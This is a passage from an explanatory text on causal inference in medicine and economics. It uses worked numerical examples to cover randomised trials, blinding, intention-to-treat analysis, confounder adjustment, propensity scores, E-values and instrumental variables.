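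These comparisons are themselves observational, because nobody assigned trials at random to use blinding. In Moustgaard and colleagues' data, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of good concealment. The team expected such confounding to make blinding look more important than it is, so it does not easily explain their finding of no difference. They recommend that trials keep blinding until someone repeats the study.

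Some trials avoid the problem by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcomes, so that only the assessors' knowledge differs. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies covering 83 such trials and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). This is the best evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, and is compatible with the lower end of Moustgaard and colleagues' interval. The effect of blinding patients is much less certain, because the interval, 0.61 to 1.34, allows for both a large exaggeration and none.

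### Two trials of coronary stents

Surgeons and cardiologists can also blind patients, though this takes more effort than making a dummy pill. Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, caused by narrowed arteries that supply the heart with too little blood. Doctors often treat it by threading a tube into the artery and placing a stent, a small mesh cylinder that holds the artery open. Patients regularly report relief, but until 2018 the evidence came from trials in which they knew which treatment they had received.

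In *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, Al-Lamee, Thompson and colleagues (2018) spent six weeks getting patients onto the best available medication, then randomly assigned 105 to a stent and 95 to a placebo procedure. Six weeks later, time on an exercise test had improved by only 16.6 seconds more in the stent group than in the placebo group, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds worse to 42.0 seconds better.

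Heavy medication may have left the stents little to improve. Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues therefore took 301 patients off their angina drugs before assigning them to a stent or a placebo procedure in the follow-up trial, ORBITA-2 (*A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, 2023). The patients wore headphones playing music, and doctors sedated them until they no longer responded to speech or touch. Those in the placebo group stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes. Staff who had seen the procedure had no further contact with the patients.

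After 12 weeks, the average daily angina symptom score was 2.9 in the stent group and 5.6 in the placebo group (lower is better). About 40% of the stent group were free of angina, compared with 15% of the placebo group. Stents added 59.5 seconds of treadmill time (16.0 to 103.0). In an unblinded trial three decades earlier, an older procedure without stents appeared to add 96 seconds. The placebo effect may account for part of that difference, though the patients and devices also differed.

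Of the two stent trials, one tested adding a stent to full medication and the other tested a stent with little or no medication. Their intervals for the effect on treadmill time overlap between 16 and 42 seconds, so chance may also explain some of the difference between their results.

Rajkumar and colleagues also tested the blinding by asking patients to guess their group and scoring the guesses on an index where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is always right. Before discharge, the index was 0.01 in the stent group and −0.09 in the placebo group. By 12 weeks it had risen to 0.19 and 0.24. Patients whose pain had vanished may have guessed that they had a stent, so the rise does not prove that anyone revealed the patients' groups.

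### Analysing people in the group they were assigned to

Patients who stop taking the drug should still be counted in the drug group, even though they did not get the full treatment, because leaving them out can bias the comparison. Suppose the drug in the trial of 1,000 patients does nothing, so that 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die in either group. Severe cases find the pills harder to take, and 150 of the 250 in the drug group stop, along with 50 of the 250 mild cases.

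| | Mild | Severe | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the drug, kept taking it | 200 | 100 | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Assigned to the drug, stopped | 50 | 150 | 65 of 200 (32.5%) |
| Everyone assigned to the drug | 250 | 250 | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Everyone assigned to no drug | 250 | 250 | 125 of 500 (25%) |

An analyst who drops the 200 people who stopped will compare 20% with 25% and conclude that a useless drug prevents five deaths in every hundred patients. Moving them into the comparison group increases the error, because that group's death rate rises to 27.1% and the apparent benefit to 7 percentage points. The drug was assigned at random, but severity influenced who kept taking it, so severity is a confounder again. Comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, which trialists call intention-to-treat analysis, gives the correct answer of zero. Al-Lamee and colleagues followed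 this rule when four patients in the placebo group suffered complications and needed the real procedure, and still counted them in the placebo group.

The Coronary Drug Project shows how different people who stop treatment can be from those who continue. The trial compared several drugs, including clofibrate, with a placebo for preventing heart disease. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of patients in both the clofibrate and placebo groups took less than 80% of their pills. Five-year mortality was 20.0% among patients assigned to clofibrate and 20.9% among those assigned to placebo. Within the placebo group, patients who took their pills faithfully outlived those who did not, although the pills contained no active drug.

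*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a similar result in women taking a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of it died at 1.56 times the rate of the others and broke their hips at twice the rate. Another study linked taking a placebo as directed to fewer road accidents. People who follow instructions probably differ in health and habits from those who do not.

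Analysis by assigned group can underestimate the effect of taking a drug when some patients don't take it. If the drug lowered the risk of everyone who took it by 5 points, but 200 of the 500 patients assigned to it never did, the trial would show a benefit of 3 points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of prescribing the drug, but not of taking it. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) estimates survival under continued pill-taking by weighting patients according to how likely they were to keep taking the pills. This works only if the researchers recorded what made people stop, so it relies on the kind of assumption that randomisation had made unnecessary.

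### Missing outcomes

Analysis by assigned group requires everyone's outcome, but trials lose track of some patients. Suppose the trial of the effective drug loses 25 patients from each group of 500, and the death rates among the rest are 20% with the drug and 25% without it. If all the missing treated patients died and all the missing untreated ones lived, the rates would be 24% and 23.8%, and the benefit would disappear. If instead all the missing treated patients lived and all the missing untreated ones died, the benefit would be nearly 10 percentage points. Losing only 5% of patients can therefore, in principle, leave it unclear whether the drug works, though such extremes are unlikely.

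Unequal losses to follow-up are a warning sign, especially if people leave for different reasons, but equal losses can also hide a problem because one group may lose its sickest members and the other its healthiest. In ORBITA-2, the symptom data covered 99.7% of patient days, but 19% of the stent group and 25% of the placebo group lacked complete treadmill results. Hospitals had suspended research visits during the pandemic, which should have affected both groups alike, and a gap of that size could be chance. The researchers repeated the analysis using estimated values for the missing results.

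The reviews do not establish how much bias missing outcomes usually cause. Page and colleagues call the influence unclear, and Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that trials with missing data underestimate effects. The findings may be inconclusive because the direction of the error depends on which participants leave. Readers can count the losses in a well-reported trial, since *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline, recommends a diagram that follows participants through each stage.

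### Randomising whole villages and schools

Social scientists can rarely blind participants, because people know whether they have received a loan or attended a training course. Those who miss out may be discouraged or try harder, and either reaction becomes part of the measured difference. Researchers can still blind the people who measure and analyse the outcomes.

Treatment can also spill over from one person to another. A household that learns about a good clinic may tell neighbours in the comparison group, which brings the two groups' outcomes closer together and makes the programme look weaker than it is. Job training can look more effective than it is if trainees take jobs that people in the comparison group would have had. In either case, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the programme.

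Cluster randomisation limits spillover between treatment and control groups by assigning whole villages, schools or neighbourhoods. *Evidence on information, access frictions, and experience in public healthcare use* describes a trial that assigned 600 neighbourhoods in Bangladesh. In each treated neighbourhood, the researcher left one randomly chosen household untreated to measure how much of the effect spread to it. *A cluster randomised controlled trial of community groups* describes a Bangladeshi diabetes trial with 12 clusters of about 10,000 people each. The trial used a "fried-egg" design, in which the programme covered whole clusters but the surveys left out people living near the borders, who were the most likely to mix with the other group.

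Assigning whole villages to treatment makes the estimate less precise, since people in one village resemble each other. If researchers survey m people per village and the correlation between two people in the same village is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 people per village and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 1,000 people provide about as much information as 513 people assigned individually. Each additional person surveyed in a village improves precision by less. With 12 villages, there are at most 924 ways to choose six for treatment, however many people live in them.

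### Carrying a result to other people

Trial participants are a selected group, because they had to be available and agree to take part. The tutorial *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* uses "generalizability" for extending a result to the population the participants came from, and "transportability" for applying it in a partly different setting. Deaton and Cartwright argue that randomisation helps with neither. A trial shows that a treatment worked in one setting, but claiming that it will work in another requires further evidence about what made it work. For instance, people who sign up for job training have often had a recent drop in wages, so the average effect on them may differ from the effect on other workers.

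The original paper cites 29 estimates of how paying families to send their children to school affects attendance, ranging from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Although all but four are positive, anyone planning a budget would need to know where in that range a new country will fall. Such payments cannot work where there is no school nearby. Scale can also change the result. A trial may show that fertiliser raises the incomes of a few farmers, but if all farmers use it, the larger harvest may lower prices enough to leave them worse off.

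One remedy is to reweight the trial's results to match the patients being treated. If a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 points in mild cases and 8 in severe ones, a trial with equal numbers of each will show an average reduction of 5 points. The expected reduction is 7.4 points in a hospital where 90% of patients are severe cases, and 2.6 in a clinic where 10% are. The calculation assumes that only severity changes the drug's effect. If age also changes it, and the hospital's patients differ in age from the trial's, the 7.4 will be wrong. Deaton and Cartwright observe that researchers then need the kind of causal knowledge that trials are supposed to make unnecessary.

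Senn prefers this half of their argument to the half about balance, but he considers the problem less serious than errors within a trial, at least in medicine. He argues that a treatment's effect rarely varies much between patients if both its overall effect and the differences between patients are small. If the differences between patients are large, they are a strong reason to protect the comparison within the trial, which is where randomisation is most useful. If the treatment's effect is large, it may not be in patients' interests to keep testing it in one subgroup after another while other treatments wait for a trial.

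Most of Deaton and Cartwright's examples come from economics, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But medicine does have cases where the average misleads. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* describes a European trial of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, in which the operation appeared to raise mortality by about 0.5%. When the researcher Peter Rothwell looked only at data from the trial's patients with severely narrowed arteries, he found that the operation was beneficial.

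## Adjusting for confounders when nobody randomised

Researchers cannot assign people to smoke for thirty years, and patients who need a decision this month cannot wait five years for a trial's result. In such cases, researchers use records of treatments that doctors or patients chose, or that circumstances determined, and try to estimate what would have happened to the treated people without the treatment. In the drug example, this is the 34% death rate that the hospital's records do not contain.

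Most of the work of adjusting for confounders comes before and after the statistical analysis. In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) worked through the whole procedure using the records of 18,121 intensive-care patients with sepsis, to test whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to the usual salt solution saves lives. They found that common mistakes in study design, choice of confounders and estimation distorted the results equally.

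### Writing down the trial

The analyst begins by describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then copies each part of it as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists call the imagined trial the target trial and the copying target trial emulation. For the drug example, the plan might look like this:

| | The trial | The hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | New patients who have never taken the drug | Patients with a first diagnosis and no earlier prescription |
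| Treatments compared | The drug from the day of diagnosis, or no drug | A prescription on that day, or none |
| Who assigns them | A computer, at random | Doctors, so the analyst must adjust for severity |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day of diagnosis |
| Outcome | Death within a year | Death within a year, from the death register |

In a trial, a patient qualifies, joins a group and begins follow-up at a single moment, called time zero. Records have no such moment until an analyst picks one, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains how the choice goes wrong. Suppose 200 people have lung cancer and surgery does nothing for them. Doctors plan to operate on 100 of them six months after diagnosis. In each group of 100, 20 people die within those six months and 20 die later. An analyst who sorts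 the patients by whether they had surgery puts the 20 who died waiting for it into the no-surgery group. The death rate is then 25% with surgery (20 of 80) and 50% without it (60 of 120), so surgery appears to halve the risk of dying. The six months are known as immortal time, because patients had to survive them to be counted in the surgery group.

One remedy is to put a copy of every patient in both groups at diagnosis, when either plan was still possible, and to stop counting a copy once the patient departs from its plan. At six months, 80 of the 160 survivors have surgery, so each group keeps 80 copies. The analyst gives each of these a weight of 2 to make up for the 80 that are no longer counted. Each group then has 40 early deaths and 20 × 2 = 40 later ones, or 80 deaths among 200 patients, which is the correct 40%. With real patients, the weights are right only if the records include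 whatever determined who had surgery.

These errors can be larger than the effects under study. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the hazard ratio (the ratio of the rates at which events occur in two groups) was 0.56 with immortal time in the design, suggesting a large benefit, and 1.12 without it, suggesting none.

Including people who were already taking a treatment when follow-up began causes a different problem, because those it harmed early have died or stopped taking it. One study of hormone therapy compared current users with non-users and found less heart disease among the users. A reanalysis of the same data compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it and found more heart disease among the starters, as a trial had. Research on statins and cancer suffered from both errors. Long-term users appeared to have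 about a quarter of other people's odds of lung cancer (odds ratio 0.23), but a trial emulation that compared people starting statins with people not starting them found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02.

Hansford and colleagues report that more than 75% of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias of this kind. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives 70% for what appears to be the same sample.

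The TARGET guideline, which the medical journal *JAMA* published in September 2025, is meant to make such errors visible. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues describe its 21 items in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Researchers must describe each part of the target trial and how they reproduced it, state their assumptions about confounding, and report how much the result depends on their choices. They should avoid the phrase "emulated trial", which could lead readers to think the patients were randomised. *PLOS Medicine* now asks researchers to follow the guideline in new emulation studies, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*. Following it does not make a study sound, and Cashin and colleagues say that readers should not use it to score quality.

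Copying a trial's design removes only the errors that analysts introduce themselves. Doctors still chose the patients, so the confounding remains.

### Choosing what to adjust for

The next step is to draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the drug example, arrows run from severity to the drug, from severity to death and from the drug to death. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for applying machine learning to clinical records, puts this step before any modelling and recommends that clinicians help with it. The diagram helps analysts choose which variables to adjust for, since adjusting for some of the variables in the records can bias the estimate.

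Suppose a drug saves lives only by lowering blood pressure, and half the patients in a trial receive it. A month later, 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones have normal blood pressure. Of the patients with normal blood pressure, 10% die, and of the rest, 30% die. The death rate is therefore 14% with the drug and 26% without it. But an analyst who compares patients with the same blood pressure at one month will find the same death rate with and without the drug, and conclude that the drug does nothing. Blood pressure at one month is a consequence of the treatment, so adjusting for it removes the benefit of lowering it.

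The records alone cannot show whether a variable is a confounder or a consequence. *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work* (Grilo, 2025), a repost of an essay by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of alcohol, food and weight. Perhaps eating more makes people both drink more and weigh more, and drinking itself adds no weight. Or perhaps drinking makes people eat more, and the food adds the weight. In both cases, drinkers weigh more, but the difference vanishes among people who eat the same amount. A trial that made people drink more would raise their weight only in the second case, so adjusting for food gives the right answer only in the first.

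A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for one can create an association out of nothing. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* imagines an experiment that randomly assigns people to religious or civic settings, which have no effect on their health. Religious settings make people more cooperative, and so does good health. Suppose the experiment has 400 people, 100 in each combination of setting and health:

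| | Cooperative | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Civic setting, good health | 50 | 50 |
| Civic setting, poor health | 20 | 80 |
| Religious setting, good health | 80 | 20 |
| Religious setting, poor health | 50 | 50 |

Half the people in each setting are in good health. Among cooperative people, however, 50 of 70 in civic settings are healthy (71%), compared with 80 of 130 in religious settings (62%). Among uncooperative people, the figures are 38% and 29%. Adjusting for cooperativeness therefore makes religious settings appear to reduce the share of healthy people by 10 points, even though people were assigned to settings at random. This happens because religious settings and good health both make people more likely to be cooperative, so a cooperative person in a civic setting is more likely to be healthy than one in a religious setting.

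Researchers can unintentionally adjust for a collider through the way they select people. Doutreligne and colleagues give an example from billing. Albumin is expensive, so hospitals are more likely to enter a sepsis code for patients who receive it. Among patients on salt solution alone, only the most severe cases get the code. A study that selects patients by that code will compare ordinary albumin patients with very ill patients on salt solution, which makes albumin look better than it is. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the people tested were mostly severe cases and health workers. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes how this made health workers seem to have some protection from severe disease. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* applies the point to clinical records in general, since people enter them only by using health care.

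A useful rule is to adjust only for variables settled before the treatment began. This excludes every consequence of the treatment, but not every collider. In the cervical cancer example, the screening test is a collider, and a woman may have had it before she took up exercise.

Doutreligne and colleagues also advise against adjusting for a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty. Doing so removes some of the haphazard variation in who gets treated, and the variation that remains is more heavily confounded. Tjandra and colleagues explain that the dose of a drug should be part of the definition of the treatment rather than treated as a confounder, and that adjusting for it can mask the effect.

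### Checking overlap

Adjustment compares treated and untreated people of the same kind, so the data must contain both for each kind, a condition called overlap. If doctors had given the drug to all 500 severe cases and none of the mild ones, there would be no untreated severe cases to compare with the treated ones. A computer would still produce an estimate, but that estimate would rest on a guess about how severe cases fare without the drug.

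To check overlap, analysts usually build a model that estimates the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics. In the drug example this is 0.2 for mild cases and 0.8 for severe ones. Tjandra and colleagues suggest looking at how well the model separates the treated from the untreated. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random treated patient a higher score than a random untreated one, counting ties as half. In the example it is 0.80. A value near 1 would mean the doctors' choices were almost entirely predictable and few patients have a counterpart in the other group. A value near 0.5 could mean that treatment was close to random, or that the model is too crude to detect the pattern. Tjandra and colleagues therefore recommend also asking the people who make the treatment decisions.

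Thin overlap also makes estimates unreliable. If doctors had treated 495 of the 500 severe cases, the estimate of how all 500 would fare without the drug would depend on the other five. One more death among those five would raise the estimated death rate of untreated severe cases by 20 percentage points and change the overall estimate by 10. Adjusting for more variables tends to make overlap worse, because patients who match on three characteristics may not match on thirty. Doutreligne and colleagues warn about this problem when adjusting for hourly measurements and clinical notes.

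When overlap is poor, analysts can estimate the effect in a narrower group. Estimating the average effect in all patients requires that every patient could have been either treated or untreated. According to *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics*, estimating the effect on the treated requires only that every treated patient could have gone untreated. Overlap weighting gives most weight to patients whose treatment was least predictable. The result may be more reliable, but it no longer applies to all patients.

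### Estimating the effect

The simplest estimate comes from stratifying, which means comparing treated and untreated people within each kind of patient and averaging the differences. If x is a kind of patient and P(x) is that kind's share of all patients, then

effect = Σₓ P(x) × (E[Y | treated, x] − E[Y | untreated, x]).

In the drug example, the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × (5 − 10) + 0.5 × (35 − 40) = −5 percentage points, the true effect. Its standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a trial of the same size that blocks on severity, because the doctors left only 100 severe cases untreated and gave the drug to only 100 mild ones.

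Stratifying soon runs out of patients. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define over a million kinds of patient, most of whom will not appear in any hospital's records. Weighting by the propensity score, e(x), avoids the need for a separate comparison within each kind. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment he or she actually received:

average outcome with treatment = (1/n) × Σ Y / e(x), summed over the treated,

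average outcome without treatment = (1/n) × Σ Y / (1 − e(x)), summed over the untreated.

A treated mild case had a probability of 0.2 of getting the drug, so it counts 5 times, and a treated severe case counts 1.25 times. The weighted deaths are 5 × 5 + 140 × 1.25 = 200 in 1,000 among the treated and 40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 250 in 1,000 among the untreated. The difference is again −5 percentage points.

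Both methods have a weakness when there are many variables. Stratifying then needs a model of the outcome to fill the gaps, and weighting needs a model of the treatment. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and gives the right answer if either is correct. Let m₁(x) be the predicted outcome with treatment. The estimate of the average outcome with treatment is

(1/n) × Σ [ m₁(x) + T × (Y − m₁(x)) / e(x) ],

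where the sum runs over all patients and T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The formula takes the prediction for everyone and corrects it by the weighted errors among the treated. The average outcome without treatment has a matching formula.

Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 29% death rate with the drug for everyone. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors add up to 200 − 290 = −90 deaths per 1,000, which lowers the estimate from 29% to the correct 20%. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a score of 0.5, the predictions already average 20%. The errors among the treated cancel out within each severity group, so the correction is zero. If both models ignore severity, the estimates are 29% with the drug and 16% without it, and the drug again appears to raise the death rate by the full 13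 points.

Machine learning can improve both models. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, explain that classical methods often assume a simple form, such as a straight line, for the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes. Flexible algorithms don't need that assumption, and can also use scans and written notes. They usually need larger samples, so a plain regression is often better for a small study.

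Analysts can get the treatment effect wrong if they use a flexible algorithm to predict the outcome with and without the treatment and then subtract. Tjandra and colleagues point out that errors in either prediction carry over into the difference. Many algorithms also shrink the influence of weak predictors to avoid fitting noise, so if the treatment is one weak predictor among thousands, its estimated effect may shrink to nothing.

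Doubly robust estimation limits the damage. Suppose that for some kind of patient the true average outcome with treatment is m and the true propensity is e, while the models give m̂ and ê. The formula then gives, on average, m̂ + (e/ê)(m − m̂), and its error is

(m̂ − m) × (1 − e/ê).

The error in a doubly robust estimate is the error in one model multiplied by the error in the other. If the predicted death rate is 4 points too high and the true propensity is nine-tenths of the estimated one, the result is off by only 0.4 points. Analysts usually fit the models on one part of the records and apply them to another, so that a model cannot benefit from having memorised a patient's outcome. In the albumin study, Doutreligne and colleagues compared methods against published trials, and the most reliable was a doubly robust method with random forests, which average many decision trees.

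### Unconfoundedness

Every method in the previous section assumes unconfoundedness, which means that among people alike on the recorded characteristics, treatment is as good as random. In symbols, (Y₁, Y₀) is independent of T given x. Better algorithms do not weaken this assumption, because they can only adjust for what the records contain.

No amount of data can prove this assumption. In the drug example, 10% of the untreated mild cases died, and the analyst assumes that 10% of the treated mild cases would also have died without the drug, but nobody observed what would have happened to them without it. Suppose instead that the drug does nothing, and that within each severity group the doctors chose to treat the patients with better prospects. Then 5% of the treated mild cases and 35% of the treated severe cases would have died even without the drug. The hospital's table would be identical,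 but the true effect would be zero instead of −5 percentage points.

Unconfoundedness also fails when the right confounder is recorded with errors. Suppose a clerk enters severity wrongly for a random 20% of patients. The patients recorded as mild then include 160 treated people, of whom 80 are really severe cases, and 340 untreated people, of whom 20 are. The death rate is 20% for the treated people and 11.8% for the untreated. Among patients recorded as severe, the rates are 33.2% and 25%. The drug appears to raise the death rate by 8.2 points in both groups.

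| Patients with severity misrecorded | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points better |
| 5% | 0.2 points better |
| 10% | 3.4 points worse |
| 20% | 8.2 points worse |
| 50% | 13.0 points worse |

An error rate of 5%, which would be respectable in most hospital databases, hides almost all of the benefit. At 50%, recorded severity is unrelated to true severity, so adjusting for it has no effect. Crude categories cause the same problem, because sorting patients into two groups when their illness varies continuously leaves differences in severity within each group.

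The economist Emily Oster thinks such leftover confounding is so large in studies of diet and child development that adjustment is hopeless as a way to find causes there. In *Why I Look at Data Differently*, she describes what happened after research in the early 1990s suggested that vitamin E was good for health. The people who started taking it were richer, more educated and less likely to smoke. Over about a decade, the association between vitamin E and lower mortality went from mild to strong, even after adjustment, although the vitamin had not changed. She also describes a study of breastfeeding and IQ in which the advantage of breastfed children shrank when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as the parents' education, and disappeared when they compared siblings. Siblings share parents and usually a home, but the comparison is still not randomised, because a mother may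 have a reason to breastfeed one child and not another.

Oster's examples involve choices people make for reasons nobody records. Adjustment is more likely to work when whoever chose the treatment relied mainly on recorded measurements, as doctors in intensive care often do. Hansford and colleagues add that comparing two drugs for the same condition, rather than one drug with no treatment, can reduce confounding by indication, since patients in both groups were ill enough to need treatment.

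### Placebo tests

Although unconfoundedness cannot be proved, a placebo test can sometimes show that it is false. The analyst repeats the study with an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. Any apparent effect must then come from bias or chance. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that, to detect confounding, the outcome must also share the confounders that the analyst is worried about. They advise deciding in advance what will count as no effect.

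Flu vaccines suit this test because flu is seasonal. People who get vaccinated may be more careful about their health, which would make the vaccine look better than it is, or they may be sicker to start with, which would make it look worse. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, judged 19 of 23 observational studies of the vaccine to be at high risk of one or both biases. A Finnish study, *Spotlight influenza*, checked for them by comparing how often vaccinated and unvaccinated elderly people went to hospital with respiratory infections outside the flu season. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar check for COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines are thought to have no effect on infection in the first ten days, so a method that finds protection then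 is biased.

Passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose the drug in the main example takes two days to work, and that 1% of mild cases and 4% of severe ones die within those two days. Without adjustment, there would be on average 17 early deaths in the treated group and 8 in the untreated group. The drug cannot have caused the difference, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen, so even confounding this strong could go unnoticed in 1,000 patients. The test would not detect a confounder that affects only later deaths.

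Tjandra and colleagues also suggest replacing the real treatment with an invented, ineffective one and checking that the method finds no effect. This can expose a faulty model, but not a confounder that is missing from the records. They want researchers to present estimates from observational data as hypotheses, since no record contains the true effect to check them against.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

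Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong confounding would have to be to explain a result away. The idea goes back to the argument over smoking and lung cancer. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, recount the reasoning that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published in 1959. If a hidden factor, and not smoking, gave smokers nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

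Later work made the reasoning more exact. Let a be the ratio by which the hidden confounder is more common among the treated, and b the ratio by which it raises the risk of the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) introduced a bound on the damage, which is that such a confounder can change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, is the size that a and b must both reach for B to equal the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting a = b = E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and the larger solution is

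E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the drug example, the crude risk ratio is 29/16 = 1.81, so the E-value is 1.81 + √(1.81 × 0.81), or about 3.0. A hidden confounder tied to both treatment and death by risk ratios of 3 could therefore make a harmless drug look this bad. Severity has stronger ties to both. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, a ratio of 4. They die 4 times as often as mild cases among the untreated, and 7 times as often among the treated. VanderWeele and Ding use the larger figure, which gives B = (4 × 7)/(4 + 7 − 1) = 2.8. Dividing 1.81 by 2.8 gives 0.65, so confounding this strong could hide the benefit of a drug that cuts the risk by about a third. The true ratio is 20/25 = 0.80, which is above this lower bound.

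VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. Here that end is 1.42 and its E-value is 2.2. In a study they use as an example, babies fed only on formula died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed babies. The E-value is 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit, so a confounder would have to be fairly strong to account for the finding.

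An E-value means little without some knowledge of which confounders are plausible. It refers to confounding beyond what the analyst has adjusted for, and badly measured confounders can make it misleading. With 20% of severities misrecorded, the adjusted risk ratio is 1.45 and the E-value is 2.3. An analyst who believes the adjustment has dealt with severity might struggle to think of another confounder that strong, when the remaining confounding comes from the part of severity that the adjustment missed.

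Researchers seldom use the E-value to question their own results. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values for original data, and only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened a main result. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to matter and 1.82 where they thought it was not, so their conclusions can hardly have depended on the size of the E-value. The arithmetic is not the obstacle, since three of the four language models that Xiang and colleagues tested reproduced all 11 E-values exactly from the results of published studies, without being given the formula.

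### When an accident or a rule assigned the treatment

Sometimes something close to chance decides who gets treated, and researchers can use this to estimate the treatment's effect without measuring every confounder. Designs that do this replace the unconfoundedness assumption with others.

An instrumental variable affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose two doctors in the drug example work on alternate days, and the first prescribes the drug to 70% of patients and the second to 30%. If 21.5% of the first doctor's patients die and 23.5% of the second's, treating 40 more patients in every hundred is associated with 2 fewer deaths, so the drug's estimated effect is −2/0.4 = −5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use severity, but it assumes that patients do not choose their day according to how ill they are, and that the two doctors' care differs only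 in the prescribing. It also assumes that any patient who would get the drug from the second doctor would get it from the first. The result then applies to patients whose treatment depended on which doctor was on duty. Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies chance errors, and with 500 patients per doctor the standard error is 6.6 points. The TARGET guideline does not cover such studies, which need to report other information.

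A cut-off score can also determine who receives a treatment. Oster gives the example of a selective high school that admits students who score 150 or more on a test. Students who scored 149 and 150 are nearly the same, so comparing them shows the school's effect on students near the cut-off. This design, regression discontinuity, assumes that students cannot control which side of the cut-off they land on, and that nothing else changes at the same score. It gives no direct evidence about students far from the cut-off, such as those who scored 180.

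Inherited genes provide a third source of near-random assignment, since chance largely decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. If a variant raises cholesterol, researchers can compare people with and without it to estimate cholesterol's effect on the heart, provided that the variant affects the heart only through cholesterol. Recruitment can bias this comparison. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* explains that a variant may be distributed almost at random in the population but not in the study's sample. If people with high cholesterol are more likely to take part, participation is a collider, and the variant can become associated in the sample with diet or any other cause of high cholesterol.

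## How often adjusted estimates match trials

Nobody can prove unconfoundedness from records alone, but where a trial of the same treatment exists, researchers can compare its result with an adjusted estimate. They usually replace the trial's randomised control group with untreated people from ordinary records, adjust for whatever those records contain, and measure how far the new estimate is from the trial's. The trial has a margin of error too, so even a faultless adjustment would sometimes fail to match it.

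### A job-training programme

In the mid-1970s an American programme, National Supported Work, provided up to a year of training to people employers rarely hired, including women on welfare and men who had been addicted to drugs, committed crimes or dropped out of school. The programme assigned places at random. The economist Robert LaLonde compared 297 men who trained with 425 who did not, and estimated that the programme had raised men's 1978 earnings by $886.

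He then replaced the 425 with men from two public surveys, as an analyst without a trial might have done. LaLonde published the exercise in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe it and rerun it with modern methods. The survey men had led very different lives:

| | Trained men | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
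| Number of men | 297 | 15,922 | 2,490 |
| Average earnings in 1975 | $3,070 | $13,650 | $19,060 |
| Unemployed in 1975 | 37% | 11% | 10% |
| Married | 17% | 71% | 87% |
| Dropped out of high school | 73% | 30% | 31% |

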